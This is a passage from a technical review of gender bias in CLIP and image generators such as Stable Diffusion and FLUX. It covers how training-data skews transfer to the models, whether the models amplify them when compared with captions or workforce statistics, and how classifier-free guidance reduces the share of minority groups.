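|---|---|---|
| CLIP, pictures from LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, the two other collections | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. It was weaker for So-B-IT, probably because adjectives often describe things rather than people. It was also weak in a separate test of 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, although all but one of the crime words leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP. The team attributes this to the small number of words. Another likely reason is that when nearly every word leans the same way, there is little variation for a fitted line to explain.

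This is strong evidence of bias transfer, and it covers far more words than earlier studies of a few dozen occupations. But the line predicts individual words only roughly. With an R² of 0.64, its typical error is 60% of the standard deviation of the values it predicts (the square root of 0.36). If the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across words, the predictions would typically miss by about 18 points.

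### Why a good fit cannot show amplification

R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope. In the invented example below, the training data predict the bias in all three models perfectly, with an R² of 1.

| Share of women | Training data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 20% | 35% | 5% | 10% |
| Baker | 40% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Teacher | 60% | 55% | 65% | 30% |
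| Nurse | 80% | 65% | 95% | 40% |

Model A halves every skew, and Model B enlarges every skew by half. Model C amplifies the skew towards men for mechanics and bakers but reverses the skew towards women for teachers and nurses. In each case the model's shares lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the data's shares, so R² is 1 even though the three models change the skews in different ways. R² does not depend on how steep or how high the line is. The finding that the data explain 60–70% of a model's bias therefore does not mean that the model copied 60–70% of its bias from the data and added the rest.

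Even the slope of the line would not show whether CLIP amplifies the skew in its training data. The skew in the data is a share of pictures, while the skew in CLIP is a standardised difference in similarity (d), so a d of 0.5 cannot be compared in size with a share of 25%.

Skew is measured as a share of pictures in both the data and Stable Diffusion's output, so the two can be compared directly. Girrbach and colleagues suspect an S-shaped relationship, in which a moderate skew in the data becomes an extreme one in the output, which would be amplification. They also found reversals, in which many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produced mostly pictures of men. Stable Diffusion may therefore resemble a mixture of Models B and C. Neither pattern is consistent, though, as replacing the straight line with a cubic curve raised R² by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

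In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) had already made the direct comparison for 150 occupations. They found 1.83 million pictures of these occupations in LAION-5B and compared the share of women in them with the share in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model amplified the skew for 56% of the occupations, roughly matched it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. Among both the occupations that leaned towards women and those that leaned towards men, the median occupation was further from an even split in the generated pictures than in the data. Teachers were close to balanced in the data but skewed in the generated pictures, and the skew for "aide" changed direction.

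Amplification was therefore the most common result in that study, but far from universal. The comparison also assumes that a caption containing "firefighter" is equivalent to the prompt "A photo of the face of a firefighter". According to *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), the mismatch between captions and prompts makes a LAION-5B baseline hard to estimate, even for a single occupation such as "lawyer".

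### The unexplained 30 to 40%

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to more complicated effects of the data or to amplification by the models. Measurement error is another explanation. The remaining variation also includes words for which the model reduced a skew, because points below the line count as much as points above it.

Chance in the generated pictures is a small source of error. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which also used 100 pictures per occupation, gives a margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points either way, or a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true shares vary between words by 30 points, as assumed above, this chance error explains less than 3% of the variation.

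Errors in the data counts could matter more. A word needed only 100 captions to qualify, and some of those pictures show no people, or both men and women. If 30 usable pictures remain and the true share is 50%, the measured share has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The word may also have nothing to do with the person shown, as when "client" refers to software. Schuhmann (2021) explains in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* that duplicates were identified by their links and captions, so the same picture can remain in the collection under several addresses. One popular stock photograph of a plumber could also count many times. Errors like these generally weaken the fit and make the data look less influential than they are.

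Shared labelling errors, by contrast, can make the fit look stronger. InternVL3 helped create the labels for the training data and also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures. If it tended to label anyone in a hard hat as a man, it would make the same mistake in both sets. This cannot be the main explanation, because the CLIP test on Phase used pictures labelled by people, and its R² was still at least 0.57.

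For Stable Diffusion, LAION-400M is also an imperfect stand-in for the real training data. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers trained version 1.1 on the English part of LAION-5B, which has about two billion pairs, and then on 170 million high-resolution pictures. Version 1.4 had further training on pictures that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive. *Data Matters Most* found stronger skews in CLIP-type models trained on the two-billion-pair collection than in those trained on LAION-400M. However, versions 1.1 and 1.4 gave almost the same R², so selecting attractive pictures seems to have had little effect on which words lean towards which gender.

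The text encoder's effect is harder to measure. Stable Diffusion 1 uses OpenAI's CLIP to encode the prompt, and the developers kept CLIP fixed while they trained the image generator. CLIP's associations with "sailor" therefore come from OpenAI's private training data, which outside researchers cannot analyze. Friedrich and colleagues found gender stereotypes in CLIP as well as in the data and the generated images. Because CLIP's training data are private, they concluded that it is difficult to attribute the change in skew to any one component.

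### Indirect co-occurrence

The transfer test counts only pictures in which a word and a person of known gender appear together, but a model can also link a word to a gender indirectly. Suppose "milliner" (a maker of hats) appears mostly in captions of pictures that show hats, ribbons and lace but no people. The direct count for "milliner" would include very few pictures. But if lace and ribbons appear with women elsewhere in the collection, CLIP will place pictures of lace near pictures of women. It will also place "milliner" near pictures of lace, so the word ends up closer to women than to men.

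Girrbach and colleagues call this second-order bias transfer and leave it for future work. They think accounting for it is a more promising way to improve the predictions than fitting more complex curves to the direct counts.

Colour may be one such connection. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that pink acts as a cue for "female" in vision-language models. Its experiments traced the models' gender associations to pretraining rather than post-training, and to the part of the model that processes pictures rather than the language model. The models probably learned the cue because pink objects and women often appear together in the training pictures. If so, an occupation often photographed in pink surroundings could become linked to women in a way that its direct count does not show.

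One simple way to measure the indirect path would be to average the share of women associated with each of the other words in a category's captions. Suppose lifeguards are 50% women in the direct count, and their captions often contain "beach" (65% women across the collection), "swimsuit" (85%) and "rescue" (30%). If the three words are equally common in those captions, the indirect measure is 60%. Adding this measure to the fit as a second predictor would show whether it explains some of the remaining variation.

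If a model then drew 60% of its lifeguards as women, it would have amplified the skew relative to the direct count. But the extra 10 points would have come from the training data, and the model's design need not have contributed. A gap between a model's output and the direct counts is therefore amplification by the usual measure, but it is weak evidence of what caused the increase.

### Prediction and cause

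Girrbach and colleagues showed that the data predict the bias, but they did not prove that the data cause it, because they did not retrain a model on altered data. Web collections also resemble one another. When the team labelled CC12M, a separate set of 12 million captioned pictures, they found a similar mix of people. Counts from LAION-400M might therefore predict the skews of a model that was never trained on it, and the Stable Diffusion result comes close to showing this.

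Models may also bias the data, because OpenAI's CLIP filtered the image-text pairs in LAION-400M. If it removed images captioned "nurse" more often when they showed men than when they showed women, part of the skew in the dataset would come from OpenAI's model rather than from the web.

The most direct test would be to rebalance the collection, retrain the model and see whether the skews change. Comparing existing models gives weaker evidence but requires no retraining. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured associations in 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, such as whether a model places pictures of young people closer to pleasant words than it places pictures of old people. In a regression that also included model size, architecture and dataset size, the choice of dataset was the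 strongest predictor of these biases, and architecture made little difference. This supports a causal role for the data, because the bias varied with the dataset and not only between words within one model. But the datasets were not assigned at random, and associations with pleasantness are a different kind of bias from the skews in pictures of sailors and nurses.

The team's results on whether racial bias in the data carries over to the models were inconclusive. Too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. In LAION-400M, the share of Middle Eastern people triples in pictures with crime words, but the transfer test cannot measure how much of that increase reaches the models.

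## Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers: amplification that depends on the comparison

The claim that image generators amplify stereotypes is based largely on pictures of people at work. Three audits from 2022 and 2023 made this claim about Stable Diffusion by comparing its pictures with American labour statistics. A later study compared the pictures with the model's training images instead and traced most of the apparent amplification to the way people write captions.

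### Three audits against the American workforce

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with the prompt "A photo of the face of", followed by the job. To label the faces, they averaged CLIP's representations of photographs of people in each self-reported gender and racial group, then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. By this method, 99% of the generated software developers were White, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. All the generated flight attendants were women, although women are only a slight majority of real ones. Most of the generated chefs were White and most of the generated cooks, a lower-paid job, were not, although a larger share of cooks than of chefs in the United States describe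 themselves as White.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) studied three image generators across 146 professions in *Stable Bias*. They didn't want to assign a gender to people who do not exist, so they had another model caption the pictures and counted the captions that mentioned a woman or a man. Women's share of these captions was 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The average share of women in the same professions was 47%. The pictures were therefore skewed towards men, but this doesn't by itself show that the generators strengthened stereotypes, because drawing more male nurses would also lower women's average share.

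Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) reached a much larger audience. Its reporters generated 5,100 pictures, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three crime-related keywords, and labelled perceived gender by hand. Women made up about 3% of the judges in the pictures, compared with 34% of American judges. The reporters classified skin tone from the average colour of each face, and 70% of the fast-food workers in the pictures had darker skin, although 70% of American fast-food workers are White. As Bloomberg pointed out, skin tone is not the same as race, so this comparison is less exact than the one for gender.

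Bloomberg justified the American baseline by saying that American material dominates the web and most of the captions are in English. That is a fair reason to choose the United States over another country, but it doesn't show what the training pictures look like. People put photographs of judges online for reasons that have little to do with how many judges there are.

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) counted the women in LAION pictures whose captions name an occupation, and in Stable Diffusion's pictures of the same occupation. The table below compares some of their figures, for version 1.4 and the prompt that Bianchi and colleagues used, with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics workforce shares cited in *Newer Is Not Fairer*.

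| Share of women | US workforce | LAION pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 31% | 15% | 3% |
| Scientist | 48% | 33% | 26% |
| Engineer | 16% | 21% | 3% |
| Mechanic | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| Pilot | 9% | 30% | 35% |
| Nurse | 87% | 89% | 100% |

For CEOs, women's share is 28 points lower in the generated pictures than in the workforce, but it was already 16 points lower in the training pictures. For mechanics, women's share in the generated pictures is close to their share of the workforce but only a tenth of their share in the training pictures. Comparing generated pictures with labour statistics can therefore overstate or understate how much the model amplifies the stereotype.

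### From 12.57 points to 0.68

Seshadri and colleagues studied 62 occupations. For each one, they drew a random sample of 500 LAION captions that named the occupation and generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts. For engineers, the prompts described a photo of the face of an engineer, a portrait photo of an engineer, a photo of an engineer smiling, and a photo of an engineer at work. The team used CLIP to label gender in both the LAION pictures and the generated ones. They kept only pictures that showed exactly one face and for which CLIP gave one gender a probability of at least 90%.

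With T as the percentage of women in the training pictures and G as the percentage in the generated ones, amplification is the change in distance from an even split:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training pictures and 2.6% of those in the pictures generated from the first prompt. These shares are 29.4 and 47.4 percentage points from an even split, so the amplification, A, is 18 points. Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew by an average of 12.57 points across occupations and prompts.

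The "paradox" in the title is that there is no obvious reason why a model trained to fit its data should exaggerate them. The team found, however, that the captions and the prompts described different things. Captions with the word "president" often came from pictures of company presidents and sports officials, while the prompt produced heads of state, often American ones. Captions also contained far more detail, and 59.5% of them indicated the person's gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, which the prompts never did.

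The team therefore narrowed the comparison. They removed the captions that revealed gender. Separately, they replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest in meaning to the prompt, which for "teacher" meant classroom teachers rather than yoga and percussion teachers. They measured closeness with a language model other than CLIP, so that the generator's own text encoder would not influence the choice. Finally, they used the captions themselves as prompts and generated ten pictures for each.

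| Training captions in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Without gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar, without gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| All | The captions | 0.68 |
| Without gender | The captions | 2.05 |

For version 1.5, amplification also fell, from 12.07 points to 3.59 with both restrictions. Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of LAION-5B with Stable Diffusion did not separate captions that state gender from those that don't, so some of the amplification they found may have the same cause.

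### The unmarked mechanic

Removing the gendered captions makes a difference because people tend to mention what they find unusual. In LAION's pictures of mechanics, captions reveal the gender of 68% of the women but 30% of the men.

The effect is easy to work out for 1,000 pictures. At 17.6% women, these show 176 women and 824 men. Captions leave out the gender of 56 of the women and 577 of the men, so women are only 9% of the mechanics whose gender goes unmentioned. The full share is a weighted average of the two kinds of caption:

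share of women = (37% × 33%) + (63% × 9%) ≈ 18%

The first term covers captions that reveal gender, and the second covers those that don't, such as "A photo of a mechanic." Given that prompt, a generator that had learned the data perfectly would show women in about 9% of its images. The simple comparison would then give nearly 9 points of amplification, even though the model had added none.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women 1.6% of the time for the first prompt. The simple comparison gives 16 points of amplification for mechanics. A little over half of that therefore comes from the mismatch, which leaves about 7 points.

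The same pattern appears across occupations, though less clearly. The more women in an occupation's pictures, the less often the captions identify them as women, with a correlation of −0.458. Seshadri and colleagues liken the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The parallel is loose, because here the amplification shrinks within a subgroup but doesn't disappear.

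### How much the model still adds

The figure of 0.68 is the most likely to be quoted but the least informative, because more than half of the captions revealed the person's gender. If a caption says "female mechanic", the model only has to draw a woman. With captions like this, the model matched the gender in the training picture 98.4% of the time. The figure of 2.05, for captions without gender words, is more informative, but many of those captions still contain clues. One of the paper's examples describes an athlete as muscular and bearded.

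Memorised captions do not seem to explain the low figures. The team had a language model paraphrase the captions and used the new versions as prompts, and amplification was 0.69 points overall and 2.49 without gender words. So Stable Diffusion follows its data closely when the prompt is detailed, but this result doesn't show what it does with a prompt as sparse as "a photo of a mechanic".

For such prompts, the study's best estimate of amplification is 4.35 points on average, with 1.11 points for the "face" prompt and 8.72 for the "portrait photo" prompt. The team could not distinguish the amplification from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but they could for the other two. Part of the remaining amplification may come from guidance, which the team left at its default of 7.5, and part from differences between captions and prompts that the two restrictions did not remove.

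The word "portrait" in a prompt makes the model show considerably fewer women. Averaged over the study's 62 occupations, women make up 45% of people in the training pictures and 45% with the "face" prompt, so with that prompt the model exaggerates the gender differences between occupations without favouring men overall. With "portrait photo" the average drops to 29%. Luccioni and colleagues began all their prompts with "Photo portrait of" because they found it gave the most realistic pictures, and this may partly explain why women were underrepresented in their audit. Depending on the prompt, the model can also reduce, amplify or reverse the skew within a single occupation. Attorneys are 29% women in the training pictures, and 43%, 9%, 43% and 65% with the four prompts.

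### Reversed occupations and the role of CLIP

Seshadri and colleagues left reversals out of their averages, which weakens the argument. They dropped an occupation if most of the people were women in the training pictures and men in the generated ones, or the other way round. In version 1.4, nine occupations reversed with every prompt. Dentists, graphic designers, painters, supervisors and tutors went from mostly women to mostly men, while assistants, athletes, authors and reporters went from mostly men to mostly women.

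The team had a reason to exclude these occupations, since the formula cannot handle a change of direction. Dentists were 58.6% women in the training pictures and 41.4% with the first prompt. Both figures are 8.6 points from an even split, so A is zero despite a change of 17 points. But the exclusion also removes some of the largest departures from the data, such as supervisors, who fell from 65% women to 18% or less. The finding that the model mostly mirrors its data therefore applies only to occupations that kept their direction. The excluded occupations may also differ between caption samples, in which case the averages in the table do not all cover the same jobs.

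A mismatch in meaning could explain some reversals. "Painter" can refer to an artist or to someone who paints houses, and it may tend to mean one in the captions and the other in the prompt. Nobody has tested this, and the team says the reversals need more research.

Another complication is that CLIP labelled the gender of the people in the pictures and also encodes the prompts for Stable Diffusion. Seven people labelled 200 of the pictures, and CLIP agreed with their majority on 98%. Errors that affect training and generated pictures equally would also partly cancel out. The rule that discarded uncertain pictures is harder to assess, because it could remove more pictures of women than of men for jobs with helmets or masks.

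CLIP's role as the generator's text encoder matters more, because a comparison with LAION cannot show what the encoder contributes. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found that the encoded form of a gender-neutral prompt lies closer to the masculine version than to the feminine one in three versions of Stable Diffusion with two different encoders, and concluded that the bias originates in this encoding. Closeness alone doesn't establish that, and the captions-as-prompts test counts against a strong version of the claim, because those captions passed through the same encoder with little amplification. The encoder could still influence the gender shown when the prompt contains only a job title.

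Someone who types "a photo of a mechanic" still gets a picture of a man nearly every time. People who write captions tend to mention a mechanic's gender only when she is a woman, so a model that learns this convention faithfully will produce a man when the prompt doesn't specify gender. For mechanics, the training pictures and the pictures users see differ by the full 16 points, of which the model itself might have caused the 7 that remain after allowing for the captions. A developer who wants to close the gap has to look at the captions as well as the model.

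Users can also change the result through their prompts, but the control is crude. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), xAI's Grok-2 drew no women in ten pictures of CEOs with one prompt and women in all ten with another.

### Newer generators and everyday activities

Audits since 2025 cover more models and more kinds of prompt, but most again use outside baselines. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared the output of five generators with German employment statistics. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) compared 50 pictures for each of 30 professions with an equal gender split.

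In the largest of these audits, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 prompts without gender words, covering activities, places and objects as well as occupations. They generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families. They then removed pictures without a recognisable man or woman, and those that showed both, which left 2.29 million.

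Women appeared in about 88% of the pictures of baby care, 68% of those of laundry and 83% of those of shopping, but in only 3% of the pictures of mowing, 8% of those of car maintenance and 24% of those about making money. Pictures of few objects showed only men or only women, whereas pictures of most occupations showed almost only men. Studies of occupations, including most of those described here, have therefore examined an unusually extreme case.

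The team could measure amplification only for occupations, where they had workforce shares for 365 job titles. The table shows how often each model's pictures were more skewed than the American workforce.

| Model | Jobs held mostly by men | Jobs held mostly by women |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
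| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

The right-hand column needs care because Girrbach and colleagues counted a skew as reduced whenever the majority's share fell. A job that is 60% women in reality but 10% women in the pictures therefore counts as a reduction, and some of the apparent reduction in the Stable Diffusion models could be a shift towards men. The team suspects that the models also amplify gender skews in activities, but offers no baseline to confirm this.

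Whether newer models are less skewed is harder to say than the headline results suggest. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations:

| Version | Men in the pictures | Average distance from an even split (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 |

Version 3 Medium drew fewer men than any of its predecessors, and the drop was concentrated in jobs that women mostly do, where men's share fell from 65.5% in XL to 45.2%. But its pictures were not clearly less stereotyped, since the average occupation was no closer to an even split than in version 1.5, and 98% of pilots were men, up from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions.

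*Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that at most 24% of the teachers drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were women, while Seshadri and colleagues found between 58% and 87% with the same version, depending on the prompt. The prompts differ somewhat, but both sets include a plain request for a teacher at work. The two teams also used different gender classifiers, and Seshadri and colleagues filtered out unclear pictures. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used DeepFace, and one reviewer agreed with it on 48 of 50 pictures. That check is small, but it makes it unlikely that DeepFace's errors are large enough to explain the gap. Until the gap is explained, the reported differences between model generations are tentative too.

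Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024, using a measure of bias that does not directly cover gender or race. They found that general-purpose base models had become less biased, while models tuned for art and animation had become more so. Their prompts asked for 100 random objects, and their score combines objects that nobody requested, requested objects that are missing, and pictures that a classifier fails to recognise. An apple that comes with a tree therefore counts as a sign of bias, and the improvement in base models is some indication of how well they follow prompts.

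Models from the same period can differ from each other by more than any trend over time. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six open models on pictures of hospital staff. All six drew every nurse as a woman and most surgeons as men. For other roles, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly men, while FLUX.1-dev drew mostly women. A model that no longer draws mostly men can therefore still be far from balanced.

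In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested whether the setting makes a difference. They generated 66,240 pictures with four models, placing 92 roles in no particular setting, a fitting one and an unrelated one. Nurses were women in about 99% of the pictures from every model, and mechanics were men in 94% to 100%. Moving them to an unrelated setting changed these shares by at most 8 points. Kolli and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate persistence, so they don't show how a more evenly split occupation would respond. They do help narrow down why using captions as prompts made a difference in Seshadri and colleagues' study. For strongly gendered jobs, the extra detail seems to have to describe the person, not just the place or the activity.

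## Guidance in image generators: how sampling pushes towards the majority

A generator that samples could in principle show women as often as its training pictures do, but guidance reduces some of that variety to make pictures look better and match the prompt more closely. Most audits of image generators, including Seshadri and colleagues' study, keep the guidance scale fixed, so they cannot show how much guidance contributes to amplification.

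### Two predictions at every step

The usual method is classifier-free guidance, from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, developers blank out the caption for a random portion of the pictures, so the network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. To make a picture, the program runs the network twice at each step and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without the prompt + w × (prediction with the prompt − prediction without it)

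Here w is the guidance scale. If one number in the prediction is 0.50 without the prompt and 0.60 with it, a scale of 1 gives 0.60 and a scale of 4 gives 0.90. A scale of 1 therefore means no guidance, although some papers use 0 for no guidance.

For the prompt "nurse", the difference between the two predictions includes scrubs and hospital corridors. If the network has learned that nurses are usually women, the difference also includes gender, and guidance exaggerates that too.

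### What the formula implies for two groups

Ideally, guidance would draw pictures from a distribution proportional to

p(x) × p(y | x)^w

where p(x) is the probability of picture x without a prompt and p(y | x) is the probability that prompt y fits the picture. As *Don't Play Favorites* (2023) explains, raising w sharpens the second factor, which concentrates the output on pictures with the features most typical of the prompt.

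Bayes' rule turns this expression into p(x)^(1−w) × p(x | y)^w. Treating all pictures of a group as if they were alike then gives a rough formula for the share of group a:

share of a ∝ p(a)^(1−w) × p(a | y)^w

The next two examples use this simplification and invented figures. Suppose women are half of the people a model draws without a prompt, and 30% of the engineers it draws without guidance. The unprompted shares of women and men are equal, so they cancel out. At w = 2, women's share of the engineers is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%, and at w = 4 it is about 3%. A language model's temperature setting has the same effect, with T equal to 1/w.

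Now suppose women are 60% of the people without a prompt and 55% with a prompt for some occupation. At w = 4 the formula gives women a weight of 0.6⁻³ × 0.55⁴ = 0.42 and men a weight of 0.4⁻³ × 0.45⁴ = 0.64. Women's share falls to about 40%, so guidance has turned a female majority into a male one. Guidance raises the share of whichever group is more common with the prompt than without it, even if that group is a minority.

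*How I Met Your Bias* trained an image generator on handwritten digits, with 90% of the examples of each digit on that digit's own background colour. Strong guidance exaggerated the colours of the digits 0 to 5 but removed the grey from the nines, even though 90% of the nines in the training data were grey. Grey is the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes images away from the average.

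### How a sampler loses a minority

The rough formula greatly overstates what guidance does to real pictures. It predicts that a scale of 7.5 would cut a 30% share to about 0.2%. But in Seshadri and colleagues' study, which used that scale, women made up 26% of the scientists Stable Diffusion generated, compared with 33% in the training pictures. This is partly because pictures within a group are not all alike, and partly because the sampler does not produce the ideal distribution. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) points out that the guided prediction no longer corresponds to any valid probability model.

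They instead analysed the path from noise to picture. They modelled the pictures for one prompt as several clusters, or modes, and the pictures without a prompt as a single broad cloud. Guidance then acts in three stages:

- **Early**, when the picture is nearly all noise, guidance pulls it towards the prompt's overall average, multiplied by w. If women lie at −1 on some axis and men at +1, and men are 70% of the pictures, the average is +0.4. At w = 4 the pull is towards +1.6, well into the men's side.
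- **In the middle**, pictures separate into the modes. The smaller mode still attracts pictures that start near it, whatever the scale, but fewer now do.
- **Late**, guidance draws pictures closer to the centre of their own mode, so details such as pose and texture vary less.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a similar model exactly. They found that guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each mode. It also concentrates the output around the picture the sampler would make if it started from zero noise, up to a limit they derived. They found signs of both effects in large image generators.

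Their solution also allows a better estimate of how fast a minority shrinks. Take two well-separated groups on a line, with the unprompted cloud centred midway between them. It follows that a group with share s without guidance has the share Φ(√w × Φ⁻¹(s)) at scale w, where Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For a group that starts at 30%, the two formulas compare as follows:

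| Guidance scale | Ideal distribution | Guided sampler on a line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 23% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% |
| 7.5 | 0.2% | 8% |

The minority still shrinks, but much more slowly. Even this is a simplification, since real pictures vary in thousands of ways and do not form two neat clusters.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used a toy experiment with points on two rings to show that guidance can lose minority data. Eight clusters on the inner ring held 80% of the points, and eight on the outer ring held 20%. With guidance, the sampler missed all the outer clusters. Adjusting a batch of starting noises together, so that the resulting points would differ as much as possible, recovered all 16 clusters. This method also increased variety in real image generators, but the paper did not measure gender or race, and more variety in clothes and viewpoint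 does not necessarily make the mix of groups more balanced.

### Model bias and guidance bias

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separated the effect of guidance from the skew a model has without it. They split a group's total bias, its distance from a chosen target share, into two parts:

total bias = guidance bias (share at scale w − share at a reference scale) + model bias (share at the reference scale − target)

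For an ordinary model, the reference scale is w = 1, which means no guidance. If the target is 50% women, and women make up 40% of the people a model draws at w = 1 and 25% at w = 5, the model bias is 40 − 50 = −10 percentage points and the guidance bias is 25 − 40 = −15 points.

The team first tested the split on coloured digits, where each digit stood for an occupation and red or green stood for gender. In the training data, the share of red rose from 20% to 80% across the ten digits. Without guidance, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points. This gap widened as the guidance scale rose, and about two thirds of the widening occurred between the two lowest scales.

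They then guided one generator with two classifiers, each of which scored how well a noisy picture fitted the requested digit. One had learned from the original digits and the other from digits with the colour shares reversed, and the two classifiers pushed the generator's colours in opposite directions. Since the generator was the same both times, this is strong evidence that guidance can cause amplification relative to the training data, at least in a small model.

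#### A condition for fair guidance

Guidance in effect gives each picture a score for how well it fits the prompt. Kim and colleagues proved that if these scores are distributed identically in every group, the groups keep the same ratio in the ideal distribution at every guidance scale.

Guidance can change each group's share of the pictures even when the groups' average scores are equal. Suppose men and women are equally common without a prompt. Every picture of a man scores 0.6 for fit to the prompt, while half the pictures of women score 1.0 and the other half 0.2. Both groups average 0.6, so women's share is 50% at a guidance weight of w = 1. At w = 4, each score is raised to the fourth power, which gives the best-fitting pictures much more weight and raises women's share to 79%.

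The theorem applies to the ideal distribution, which real samplers only approximate. The team extended the result to the sampler's actual output only for an idealised case with normally distributed data.

Their method, StayFair, is meant to approximate this condition. When a separate classifier guides the generator, StayFair trains the classifier to give men and women similar distributions of scores. On celebrity photographs, guidance towards "smiling" moved women's share by 20.6 points across the scales tested, and StayFair reduced this to 3.5 points. For "blond hair", it reduced the shift from 39.2 points to 12.4.

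Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to retrain, so StayFair alters the empty prompt. It shifts the prompt's numerical representation along the direction between "male" and "female", by an amount chosen for each occupation. The image generator subtracts the empty-prompt prediction, so making that prediction more male pushes the finished pictures towards women.

#### Tests on three generators

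Kim and colleagues tested this on 33 occupations with the prompt "A photo of the face of", followed by the job. They generated 300 pictures per occupation at each of five scales. For each occupation, the table uses the scale at which the pictures were furthest from an even split, and it shows the average of those distances over all occupations.

| Model | Scales tested | Ordinary guidance (points) | StayFair (points) |
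|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 43.0 | 36.6 |
| FLUX.2 | 1 to 5 | 44.3 | 36.0 |

On FLUX.2, the average gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women fell from 15.9 points to 8.4, while automatic scores for image quality and match to the prompt barely changed. The benefit was smaller on Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably because the lowest guidance scale tested was 2.5 and most of the change happens at lower scales. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how much guidance contributed to the amplification remaining in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

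StayFair also helped models that other researchers had already debiased. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for fairness at a guidance scale of 7.5 drifted by 19.3 points when users changed the scale. Training one model on randomly chosen scales reduced the drift to 12.0 points, but the average distance from an even split rose from 14.1 to 16.5 points. StayFair reduced the drift to 9.4 points and left that distance almost unchanged, at 13.8.

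The larger problem is the bias that remains at any guidance scale. With StayFair, the average FLUX.2 occupation was still 36 points from an even gender split at its worst scale, or about 86 people of one gender to 14 of the other. Keeping the gender shares stable across scales cannot help much if the model already generates few women without guidance.

The method also takes a lot of computation for each new prompt, because it has to search over many generated pictures to find the right shift. A quicker version estimates the shift from ten trial pictures, though a wrong estimate can make the skew worse. On Stable Diffusion 3, the quicker version reduced the drift from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search reduced it to 7.8.

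For race, with four categories, StayFair only reduced the drift on Stable Diffusion 3 from 20.2 to 16.0 points. Guidance also did not consistently favour the largest racial group, whose share grew for authors but shrank for singers and scientists.

#### Why male majorities grow more

Girrbach and colleagues found that image generators exaggerate male majorities more often than female ones. To see whether guidance contributes, Kim and colleagues compared the lowest and highest guidance scales for 25 occupations with four prompts each, which gave 100 pairs. They used American workforce statistics to determine the majority gender in each occupation.

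| | Male-majority pairs in which the majority grew | Female-majority pairs in which the majority grew |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| FLUX.2 | 96.2% | 39.6% |

On FLUX.2, 50 of 52 male-majority pairs grew, but only 19 of 48 female-majority pairs did. Among the pairs that grew, the average increase was also larger for male-majority pairs, at 18.2 points compared with 13.1.

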